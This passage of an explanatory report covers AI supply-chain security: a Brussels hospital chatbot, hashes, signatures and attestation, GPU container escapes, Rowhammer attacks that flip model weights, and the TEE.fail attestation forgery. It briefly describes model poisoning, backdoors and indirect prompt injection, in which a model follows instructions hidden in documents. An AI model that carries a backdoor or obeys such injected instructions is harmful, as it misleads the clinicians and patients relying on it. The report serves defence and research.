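# Security of the AI supply chain: computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data

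## What an AI supply chain is made of and what it means to secure it

An AI supply chain is the set of suppliers, components and services that an organisation uses to build and run an AI system. Few organisations make all the parts themselves. A typical system runs on chips that one company designed and another manufactured. It uses a trained model from a third company and free software libraries from many more, and the model learned from text written by millions of people. A fault or an attack at any of these suppliers can harm the finished system even if its operator makes no mistake. Securing the chain means making such harm less likely, limiting it when it occurs, and having evidence that the protections work.

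### One hospital chatbot, from chip to answer

Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a chatbot inside its electronic patient records. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 staff and students had 14,910 conversations with it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to identify most of its suppliers.

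The bottom layer of the supply chain is a server that cost about $400,000 and has eight H200 graphics processors from the American company NVIDIA. Graphics processors carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits AI models. NVIDIA designs its chips and has foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them, a strategy the University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2025) calls "fabless."

The server runs Qwen3-235B, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's behaviour depends on about 235 billion weights, which are numbers set during training. Alibaba gives the weights away but has not published the text it trained the model on.

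The layer between the chip and the model is free software. vLLM loads the model's weights onto the processors and computes the answers. LiteLLM enforces usage limits and spreads requests over several copies of vLLM (attackers hijacked LiteLLM in 2026; a separate section covers this). Docling turns PDF files into plain text, and Open WebUI provides the chat window.

During the pilot a doctor asked the chatbot to explain a patient's falling oxygen saturation. A question of this kind travels as follows:

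1. The doctor opens the chatbot from within Epic, the commercial record system that the hospital has used since 2020. Epic issues a temporary pass that limits the chatbot to what this doctor may see about this patient.
2. The chatbot fetches the patient's allergies, conditions, medicines and immunisations, and then up to 20 notes and reports. It can add ten recent documents from the Brussels health network, through which the region's care providers exchange letters and results.
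3. Where the question calls for it, the chatbot searches a local copy of selected articles from PubMed, the American index of medical literature, or the hospital's own procedures, which sit in Microsoft's Azure cloud.
4. LiteLLM passes the assembled text to vLLM, which runs Qwen3 on the NVIDIA processors.
5. The answer appears in the chat window with a list of the documents behind it.

In this case the answer raised tuberculosis, which, as Griot and colleagues report, the team had not considered.

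The suppliers fall into three layers. The compute layer consists of the chips, servers, data centres and cloud services on which models train and run. For Saint-Luc, these suppliers are NVIDIA, its foundries and Microsoft's cloud. The model and software layer consists of trained models obtained from others and the code libraries used to build and run them, such as Qwen3, vLLM and LiteLLM. The data layer consists of the data that developers use to train, tune or test a model, and the suppliers of that data. The hospital sees almost nothing of this layer because Alibaba handled the data before the hospital began using the model. The patient notes and articles that the chatbot reads to answer a question are not part of the data layer, since the model does not learn from them, though a falsified letter could still lead to a wrong answer.

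Another hospital can use different products for the same layers. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run at Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo, Japan, since 14 September 2026. It uses the model Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and SGLang instead of vLLM. But it too has eight H200 processors, and its chat window is a modified version of Open WebUI, so a flaw in either product could affect the hospitals in both Brussels and Sapporo.

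A hospital can also rent the whole arrangement. OpenAI now lets clinicians query patient charts from inside its product, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). The hospital then deals with one supplier, which chooses the chips, model, libraries and training data. The hospital still depends on all of these, but it sees less of the supply chain.

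### Three layers, and other ways to divide the chain

The division of the AI supply chain into three pillars (computational capacity, AI models and software libraries, and data) comes from ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*. ANSSI is France's national cybersecurity authority, and 19 agencies from 18 other countries co-signed the document in February 2025. According to the document, each pillar has its own players, some of whom appear in more than one, and their security maturity may vary considerably. In the Brussels chatbot, for example, the same patient question passes through Microsoft, which employs thousands of security staff, and a free library, which may depend on a handful of maintainers.

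Other papers divide the chain more finely. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, uses four dimensions: data, model, application and infrastructure. Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists seven "data components" and leaves computing capacity for a companion paper. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), describes five layers, from hardware to user interface.

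| Division | Compute layer | Model and software layer | Data layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Computational capacity | AI models and software libraries | Data |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Infrastructure | Model; application | Data (training data also counts as part of the model) |
| Sherman | Left out | Models, architectures, weights, programming interfaces, development kits | Training data, testing data |
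| Plexal and GCSCC | Hardware; compute infrastructure | Algorithm and model, from the "AI core"; deployment; integration and user interfaces | Data, from the "AI core" |

A purchasing department might prefer to divide the supply chain into five categories: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Third-party services overlap with the other four, since one contract with a cloud provider can cover a chip, a model and the code that connects them. Plexal and GCSCC call areas like this, where control and accountability are split or unclear, "grey zones". Their examples include models rented over the internet, hidden dependencies in open-source libraries, and outsourced labelling of training data.

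The ways of dividing the supply chain differ most in where they place the model. ANSSI puts it with the software libraries, whereas Sherman counts the model, its architecture (the layout of its calculations) and its weights as data. Both choices are reasonable. On a disk, Qwen3 is a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as instructions. A thief can copy it and encryption can protect it, as with any confidential file. But when the model runs, those numbers determine what the system does, as software does, and the hospital obtains them as it obtains software, by downloading a version that somebody else built. The Coalition for Secure AI blurs the line further by counting training data both as part of the model and as a separate dimension. This is untidy but defensible, because training produces the weights from the data. Sherman concedes that programming interfaces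 and development kits are neither data nor models, but includes them in his list because data passes through them.

How people classify a model affects how they protect it. Those who treat it as data tend to think of leaks and access rights, while those who treat it as software think of version numbers, signatures and malware scans. None of these measures detects a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Sherman finds that established practice covers many risks to AI data, but names poisoned training data and backdoors as exceptions. ANSSI's grouping is more useful for a hospital that downloads a model, since the danger lies in what arrives with the download. Sherman's may be more useful for a company whose main worry is the theft of its own weights.

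### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that something stays secret from those with no right to it, integrity means that it stays unaltered, and availability means that it stays usable. Each property can fail in any layer of the supply chain.

| | Compute layer | Model and software layer | Data layer |
|---|---|---|---|
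| Confidentiality | Another customer of a shared cloud reads patient text left in a processor's memory | A tampered library sends the server's passwords to a stranger | A labelling contractor leaks the medical records in its care |
| Integrity | Altered firmware, the code built into a device, changes the results of calculations | Somebody swaps the model file for a modified copy | Somebody plants false dosages on web pages that a developer will collect for training |
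| Availability | A data centre loses power | A faulty library update stops the chatbot from starting | A supplier withdraws a dataset that a developer needs for retraining |

The three properties do not cover everything that can go wrong. Plexal and GCSCC argue that explainability, fairness, robustness, reproducibility and accountability matter just as much for AI. For example, doctors in Brussels used the chatbot to collect the values for a bleeding-risk score. It found the right facts in the record but misread the score's item on active bleeding. The answer was wrong even though no secret had leaked, no file had changed and the system was running.

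ANSSI divides attacks specific to AI into three types. *Poisoning* alters training data or the model's weights so that the system responds differently, either to every input or only to a specially crafted one. The second kind is called a backdoor. For example, a poisoned Qwen3 might give sensible advice about every drug but one. *Extraction* recovers confidential material, such as weights, configuration or training data, from a system after training. An attacker might question a model until it reproduces a medical record from its training data. *Evasion* alters the input, not the model, as when small changes to a scan cause an image classifier to miss a tumour.

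Extraction breaks confidentiality, while poisoning and evasion mostly break integrity and can also make a system useless. Poisoning can happen long before the buyer is involved, which makes it the purest supply-chain problem of the three. Evasion targets the finished system and needs only access to its inputs. ANSSI classes a similar attack, indirect prompt injection, separately as a risk of connecting systems to each other. The attacker hides instructions in an outside document, and the model follows them. A chatbot that imports letters from other care providers is exposed to this attack.

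### What a hash, a signature, a build record and an attestation prove

Four technical checks recur at every layer, and people often credit them with more than they deliver.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. In the usual notation, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An engineer who downloads Qwen3 can compute the hash of the files and compare it with the one on the download page. The chance that a different file would match by accident is one in 2^256, so a match proves that the engineer has an exact copy of the file used to compute the published hash. It does not prove who published that hash, because an intruder who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash.

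A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher holds a secret key and distributes a matching public one. The publisher signs the file's hash with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the developers of a PDF converter sign each release, the intruder can still swap the file but, without the secret key, cannot produce a signature that passes the check. A valid signature proves only that someone holding the secret key approved this exact file. That person could be a thief who stole the key, or a careless or malicious publisher signing a harmful file.

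Build provenance is a signed record of which process built a software package and from which source. It addresses a problem particular to software, where people read source code but computers usually install a package built from it, and the two may not match. For example, an attacker could steal a library maintainer's upload password, add a few malicious lines to a private copy of the clean public source code, and publish the resulting package as the next version. Its hash will match the one on the package site, but the package will have no record from the project's usual build service, or one that points to the wrong source, so a hospital that requires the right record will refuse it. The record proves that a named build service claims to have made the package from that version of the source, so it won't reveal the attack if the attacker adds the lines to the public source itself.

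In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. Before a hospital sends records to a rented processor, for example, it can send a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with hashes of the software it has loaded, and returns the result. The random number shows that the statement is not an old recording. The hospital then knows that something holding a key the manufacturer vouches for has just reported this software. This does not establish that the software is free of flaws or that the key is still inside the chip, and the section on TEE.fail covers an attack on the second assumption.

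These checks confirm what a component is and where it came from, but not whether it behaves well. If Alibaba had unknowingly trained Qwen3 on poisoned text, every hash and signature would still be correct. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers fix each library to a specific version with a verified hash, sign the saved copies of a model between training stages, and keep a list of data sources with a hash for each. The list would help later investigations by showing which documents went into the model, but it would not show whether the documents were true.

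### Safeguards and assurance

A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Assurance is checkable evidence that a component or safeguard is what someone says it is. People often confuse the two because a supplier's description of a safeguard reads like evidence for it.

Saint-Luc protects patient privacy mainly by running the model on its own server. Griot and colleagues report that a formal data protection assessment before launch confirmed that no patient data would leave the hospital's infrastructure. The one outside connection is to procedures and guidelines in Microsoft's cloud. According to the article, it runs through a secured gateway and reaches only administrative documents without patient data. These claims may well be true, but outsiders have only the hospital's word for them. The chatbot has to send a query out to search those documents, and a query could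 in principle carry a patient's details. A log of outgoing traffic that an independent auditor could inspect would provide assurance that this isn't happening.

Sound evidence also may not show what the buyer needs to know. Before the hospital changes models, it tests the new one on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on tasks of its own. Selected clinicians then try it for a fixed period. Good results show that the model is competent, but they are weak evidence that it has no backdoor, because a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. The hospital also records which version of the model produced each answer, which would help in investigating an incident afterward.

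Organisations can only check the suppliers they know about, so ANSSI advises them to map their AI supply chain, including datasets. A bill of materials, which lists a system's components and their origins, is the formal version of such a map and is covered in a later section. Few organisations seem to have a map. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% of participants said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations. But they came from organisations such as Microsoft, Cisco and Lloyds Banking Group, and had signed up for a workshop on the subject, so I doubt the average firm does better.

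Any failure in the chain can be examined by asking what somebody trusted, how it failed, and what would have caught it. One small failure in Saint-Luc's pilot involved no attacker. The chatbot relied on the hospital's own record interface to list every report on a patient. The interface had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the chatbot left them out of its summaries without any sign that something was missing. A doctor noticed and left a comment. Routinely comparing the chatbot's document list with the full record would have found the gap sooner and more dependably than user feedback, since Griot and colleagues report that users rated only 47 of 815 answers that month.

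## Cloud graphics processors shared by several customers

Saint-Luc's server cost about $50,000 per processor. An organisation that cannot keep such a processor busy is usually better off renting one, and the provider can keep the price down by putting several customers on one machine. In the looser form of sharing, each customer gets whole processors and shares only the rest of the server. In the closer form, customers take turns on the same processor, each for a fraction of a second, and their data can stay in its memory between turns.

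Providers often keep customers apart with containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in a closed-off part of the machine, where it can access only its own files. But all the containers on a machine share the kernel, or core, of the host, the underlying operating system that the provider controls. A program that breaks out of its container with administrator rights on the host can read and change the contents of all the others.

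Graphics processors make it harder to keep customers separate. A program sends instructions to the chip through a driver, which is software with extensive rights on the host. A container needs access to that driver, and on NVIDIA machines the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the two each time a container starts.

### The 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

In May 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported a flaw in the toolkit that let a customer take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host, outside the container and with full rights. The helper inherited settings from the container's image, the customer-written file from which the container starts. A customer could therefore include a setting that made the helper load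 and run the customer's own code with the same rights. The build file for such an image needed only three lines.

The flaw was most dangerous for services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines, because one malicious customer could have read or altered the data and models of everyone else on the machine. Wiz, which sells cloud security, warns of a risk to "thousands of organizations". It demonstrated this flaw on a test machine, but the warning is plausible because some months earlier its researchers had used similar escapes to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. A company with a machine to itself was also exposed if it ran an image from an untrusted source, even if the machine had no internet connection.

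NVIDIA published a fix, toolkit version 1.17.8, on 15 July 2025. Operators who could not upgrade at once could switch off the start-up step that ran the vulnerable helper. Amazon's cloud business gave users of its version of Linux the patched toolkit and the command for updating it (AWS, 2025), while customers of fully managed services had to rely on their provider to install the fix. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in its assessment of 18 July, which is included in the flaw's public record in the GCVE vulnerability database (GCVE, 2025).

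The patch removes this flaw but not the arrangement that made it so serious. Wiz had found another escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, so an up-to-date version number is good evidence that the known flaws are fixed but weak evidence that no others remain. Wiz advises assuming that such flaws exist and never relying on containers alone. Customers who don't trust each other should have at least one stronger barrier between them, such as separate virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a customer who escapes from a container inside it controls only that virtual machine.

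### GPUHammer: changing a neighbour's model without touching it

The second weakness lies in the memory chips, so no software update can fully repair it. The chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. This is normally harmless because the chip refreshes every cell many times a second. But a program that opens the same row often enough between two refreshes can turn a 0 in a nearby row into a 1, or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

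*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration on a separate NVIDIA graphics card of Rowhammer, in which repeatedly opening one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. The card was an RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud providers also rent out, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. A bit flipped only if the program opened a row at least 12,300 times within the card's 23-millisecond refresh period. The memory has a built-in defence that tracks the most frequently opened rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It seems able to track 16 rows at a time in each bank, a separately operated block of memory. The researchers therefore hammered up to 24 rows at once, which exceeded the defence's capacity while still allowing them to open each row about 16,400 times per refresh period, enough to flip bits.

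The team hammered four banks, about 1% of the card's memory, for 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip. They found none in two other products, an A100 data-centre processor and a laptop RTX 3080.

Flipping a single bit can ruin a model if it is the right bit. The attacker first looks for weak cells in its own share of the memory, then releases a piece containing one just before the victim's program asks for space. RAPIDS, a widely used memory manager, reassigns released pieces immediately, so the victim's weights land on the weak cell. The attacker then hammers the rows around it to flip the bit. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers. With one flip, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The team made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result.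 An attacker can also keep trying until an attempt works, and on average eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

The attack works only if attacker and victim share the same card, the card's error correction is off, and the memory manager behaves predictably. The weights must also be in 16-bit format, because none of the flips fell on the critical bit of a 32-bit weight.

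### How one flipped bit turns 0.5 into 32,768

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers, its value is

±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5 |
| After the flip | 0 | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768 |

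The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 0.2, the flip raises the weight's contribution to the sum from 0.1 to about 6,554, which outweighs all the others. Flipping a fraction bit has far less effect. A flip in the lowest one would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, and the two fraction flips that Lin and colleagues tested never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

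Checking the model file does not reveal the damage, because the flip happens in the card's memory after the weights are loaded. The file on disk is unchanged, so its hash still matches the published one and its signature is still valid, even while the running model outputs nonsense. A hardware attestation that reports hashes taken when the software loaded would not detect the flip for the same reason. Reloading the weights repairs the model until the next flip.

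### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits alongside the data. On cards like the A6000, each check byte seems to cover 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one wrong bit or detect two. All eight of GPUHammer's bit flips were single-bit errors, which the card would have repaired with error correction on.

Operators often leave error correction off because it reduces memory capacity and speed. Lin and colleagues report that on the A6000 it takes up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 of 48 gigabytes, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. These losses are small compared with the harm of a ruined model. NVIDIA pointed to error correction as the remedy in a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

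The next attacks went beyond spoiling a neighbour's model and took control of the host. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the page tables, which record the parts of the card's memory each program may use. A program that corrupts its own entry can reach everyone's memory on the card, and *GPUBreach* used that access to take over the host. It worked even with the host's IOMMU switched on, a hardware guard that limits which parts of the main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over hosts on which the IOMMU was off. Error correction still stopped all three attacks.

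It did not stop the attack described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), published in August. Earlier attacks had put most of their effort into decoy rows, which keep the built-in defence busy. Hammering the important row harder had not worked because the card merges repeated requests for one row when they come from the same small group of threads. The Toronto team found that requests from different groups stay separate, and that the defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps to exploit. Using both findings, the team made the hammering 6.6 times as intense as GPUHammer's.

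| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, error correction off | Most serious result | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined model | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | No |

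At such rates, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. With two, the card detects an error that it cannot repair and stops all work until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such crash an hour on an A6000 with error correction on. They estimate that a cloud machine under constant attack would be down for about five and a half hours a day. With three flips, the card can treat the error as a single flip, change the wrong bit and continue with corrupted data.

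Both double and triple flips can lead to a takeover. After a double flip, the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker needs less than one millisecond to gain administrator rights on the host. In four banks, the team found 94 double flips, 26 of them usable, and one triple flip, also usable. The double flips worked only with the IOMMU off, but the triple flip worked with it on. Turning on the IOMMU therefore cut the usable errors from 27 to one but did not rule out the attack, and the team had searched only about 1% of the memory, so the rest may contain more usable errors. Finding usable errors took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

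The A6000 is the only card on which the GPUThor team showed a takeover with error correction enabled. The test machine had a single customer, and an ordinary user's program gained administrator access to it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports such takeovers on all four cards that the team tested. The other three were rented, and the provider offered no way to switch error correction on. The team found no bit flips on the cards it tried with HBM, the stacked memory of large data-centre processors, or on newer GDDR6 cards. This doesn't prove those cards are safe, since better attacks raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year.

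NVIDIA has since changed its advice, which OSG (2026), an American network that pools computing capacity for research, summarised for its members in August. Error correction "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself", and updating the driver does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a card. For environments with higher security needs, it recommends its data-centre products. A full repair requires new hardware with either stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program opens each row.

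### Which safeguard stops which attack

| Safeguard | Container Toolkit flaw | Flips in another customer's model | Takeover of the host through flips | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Stops it | No | No | Staff time and restarts |
| Separate virtual machines | Confine the attacker | Only if customers do not share memory banks | Depends on the IOMMU | Some overhead, less flexible sharing |
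| Single-customer hardware | Protects other customers | Stops it | Protects other customers, not the machine | Payment for idle time |
| Error correction | No | Stops GPUHammer, not GPUThor | Stops the earlier attacks, not GPUThor | 6.5% of memory, 3–10% of speed |
| Runtime checks | Little help | Reveal it afterwards | May reveal the hammering | Computing time, staff to respond |

Virtual machines separate what runs on the main processor, but if two of them take turns on one graphics card, their data can still lie in neighbouring rows of its memory. The provider therefore has to divide the card too. Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of some NVIDIA cards, can split the memory between customers in hardware. According to *GPUHammer*, this keeps different customers out of the same memory bank, which blocks the attack on a neighbour's model. Confidential computing, the encrypted processing that a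 later section covers, has the same effect because it assigns whole processors to one customer. The team inferred both effects from the design of the features and did not test either.

Giving each customer a whole machine is the most dependable way to protect customers from each other, but also the most expensive. A customer who needs a processor for six hours a day pays for 24, when four such customers could have split the bill. The Next Web points out that this conflicts with the business model of the smaller AI clouds, which sell shared time by the hour. A dedicated machine also does not protect a customer from its own downloads. GPUThor's takeover needed only an ordinary program on the machine, and a tampered library could supply one.

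Runtime checks come closest to catching the changes that file hashes miss. An operator can periodically hash the weights in the card's memory or ask the model questions with known answers. If the check runs every ten minutes, a bit flip one minute after a check still causes nine minutes of bad answers before the next one. Test questions would expose a collapse like ResNet50's at once but could easily miss a subtler change.

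Customers can't easily find out which of these safeguards are in place. Those using a managed service usually can't see the toolkit's version, the IOMMU setting or who else is using the card, so they have to rely on what the provider tells them. Memory errors are easier to observe. Even an ordinary user can read the card's count of corrected errors, and a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. But *GPUThor* shows that this count is not always reliable. The counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and it recorded the triple flip that gave the attackers control of the host as a successful correction.

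## Confidential computing and the TEE.fail attack

A cloud provider can prevent its customers from reading one another's data, but it can normally read all of that data itself. Whoever controls the host can copy the memory of any virtual machine on it, including patient records or model weights that a program is using. Encrypting the files on disk does not prevent this, because the processor must decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing is a set of chip features meant to stop the provider from reading data in use. The chip keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs and gives the customer signed evidence that it is doing so.

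If Saint-Luc rented its server, only the patient records would need this protection, since anyone can download Qwen3's weights. A company that rents servers to run an unpublished model has to protect the weights as well.

### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

A company cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. The copy keeps working, and the thief can pass it on. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reports that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, has already leaked and cannot be recovered. The models came from Meta and Mistral.

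RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* also explains why such a theft is worthwhile. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then run the stolen copy without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

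After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Untargeted or moderate-effort professional attacks | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
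| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A major power's best team, aimed at this one target |

RAND first lists confidential computing as a security measure at SL4, qualified by "when available". *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would leave them vulnerable to determined states. This is an outsider's estimate and may be too high. The essay also mentions a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but from SL3 upwards RAND expects suppliers to be as secure as the company itself.

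Work on SL5, the top security level, has only begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the chip shields from the rest, including the operating system. On cloud servers, it is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older technology, SGX, shields a single program.

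Suppose a company wants to run its unpublished model on a rented server:

1. **Memory encryption.** The company uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts whatever that machine writes to memory, using a different key that should never leave the chip. The hypervisor, the host program that manages virtual machines, should be unable to read the contents.
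2. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the platform hashes the software loaded into it. The result is the launch measurement.
3. **Signed report.** The platform puts the measurement, its firmware version and the company's random number into a report and signs it with an attestation key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. **Check.** The company verifies the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurement with the hash it expects for its own software.
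5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the company sends the key for the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and begins to answer questions.

The provider cannot use the file it holds until the last step. After that, secrecy depends on the chip. If a false report passes the check, the company sends the key to the wrong machine and cannot get it back, just as it could not get back the weights themselves.

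Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover them too. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, the graphics processor has its own key and produces its own signed report. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks this report and then exchanges encrypted data with the graphics processor. The customer therefore depends on two chips, often from different manufacturers, and on the virtual machine that connects them.

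### What TEE.fail recovered and forged

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, LLC published an attack on this arrangement. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets other equipment record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, which a cloud provider already has.

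On Intel servers, the team recovered the key that a machine uses to certify its attestation keys. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's checks rated it as trusted. The team could use this key to sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, on any computer, even one with no protection in place. A customer following the five steps above would have accepted such a report and sent the decryption key for the weights.

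Defeating Intel's protection also let the team bypass NVIDIA's without breaking into the graphics processor. The team presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as its own. The confidential virtual machine should have prevented this, but it did not exist; the team had forged the Intel report attesting to it. The team ran two applications this way, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation with no TEE protecting them.

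The result on AMD was narrower. The team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, on a recent processor with a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This breaks confidentiality but does not give the attacker AMD's attestation key. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), attestation keys can be stolen from memory in designs that keep them there, such as SGX and TDX.

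### How repeated ciphertext gives a secret away

The attack exploits a weakness in AES-XTS, an encryption method widely used for disks, without breaking the encryption itself. AES-XTS is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, or encrypted text, as long as the key stays the same.

In a toy example, a program writes the four bits of a secret, 1011, one after another to the same address. The codes below stand for ciphertexts.

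| | First write | Second write | Third write | Fourth write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deterministic encryption | K4 | R9 | K4 | K4 |
| Encryption with a counter | K4 | T2 | B7 | M1 |

An observer who sees K4, R9, K4, K4 does not know which code means 1, but only two secrets fit the pattern, 1011 and 0100, and the observer can try both to find the right one. Without the leak, there would be 16 possibilities. For a 256-bit secret, the same leak would reduce 2^256 possibilities to two.

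The ciphertext in the second row is E(*k*, *a*, *v*), where *k* is the key, *a* the address and *v* the value. The remedy is to add a number *n* that changes with every write, giving E(*k*, *a*, *n*, *v*). Equal values then produce different ciphertexts each time they are written, as in the last row, so the observer learns nothing from the pattern.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers worked this way. But tracking the changing numbers takes memory and time, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel gave up the stronger method to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

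### Does "out of scope" answer the attack?

Neither manufacturer plans to repair the flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope.

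The reply is fair to the extent that the limit was already public. Intel (2025) points to its own 2021 publication and describes the encryption as giving limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by an attacker with physical access. Excluding physical attacks also makes sense when the attacker is remote. Neither a customer who takes over the host, as in *GPUBreach*, nor a hacker with a stolen administrator password can plug a board into the server.

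The assumption that physical attacks can be ruled out does not hold when the customer distrusts the cloud operator. The operator owns the building, buys the servers and employs the people who open them, so it is better placed than anyone to carry out such attacks. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) list the likely routes as rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access that a government compels.

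Confidential computing still makes it harder for the operator to steal model weights. An administrator could otherwise copy them remotely, but with confidential computing, software flaws aside, someone has to open the server at the rack and risk being seen. That is a serious obstacle for one dishonest employee in a well-guarded data centre, but a small one for an operator acting as a company or on a government's orders. Intel advises customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, but customers who rely on the operator's guards are still trusting the operator.

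The services most at risk are those that let anybody contribute a machine, as some blockchain networks do, because an attacker can work on the machine at home, undisturbed. WireTap, an earlier attack by the same researchers on older memory, took under 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The WireTap paper recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines.

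### Ownership checks and the attacks of 2026

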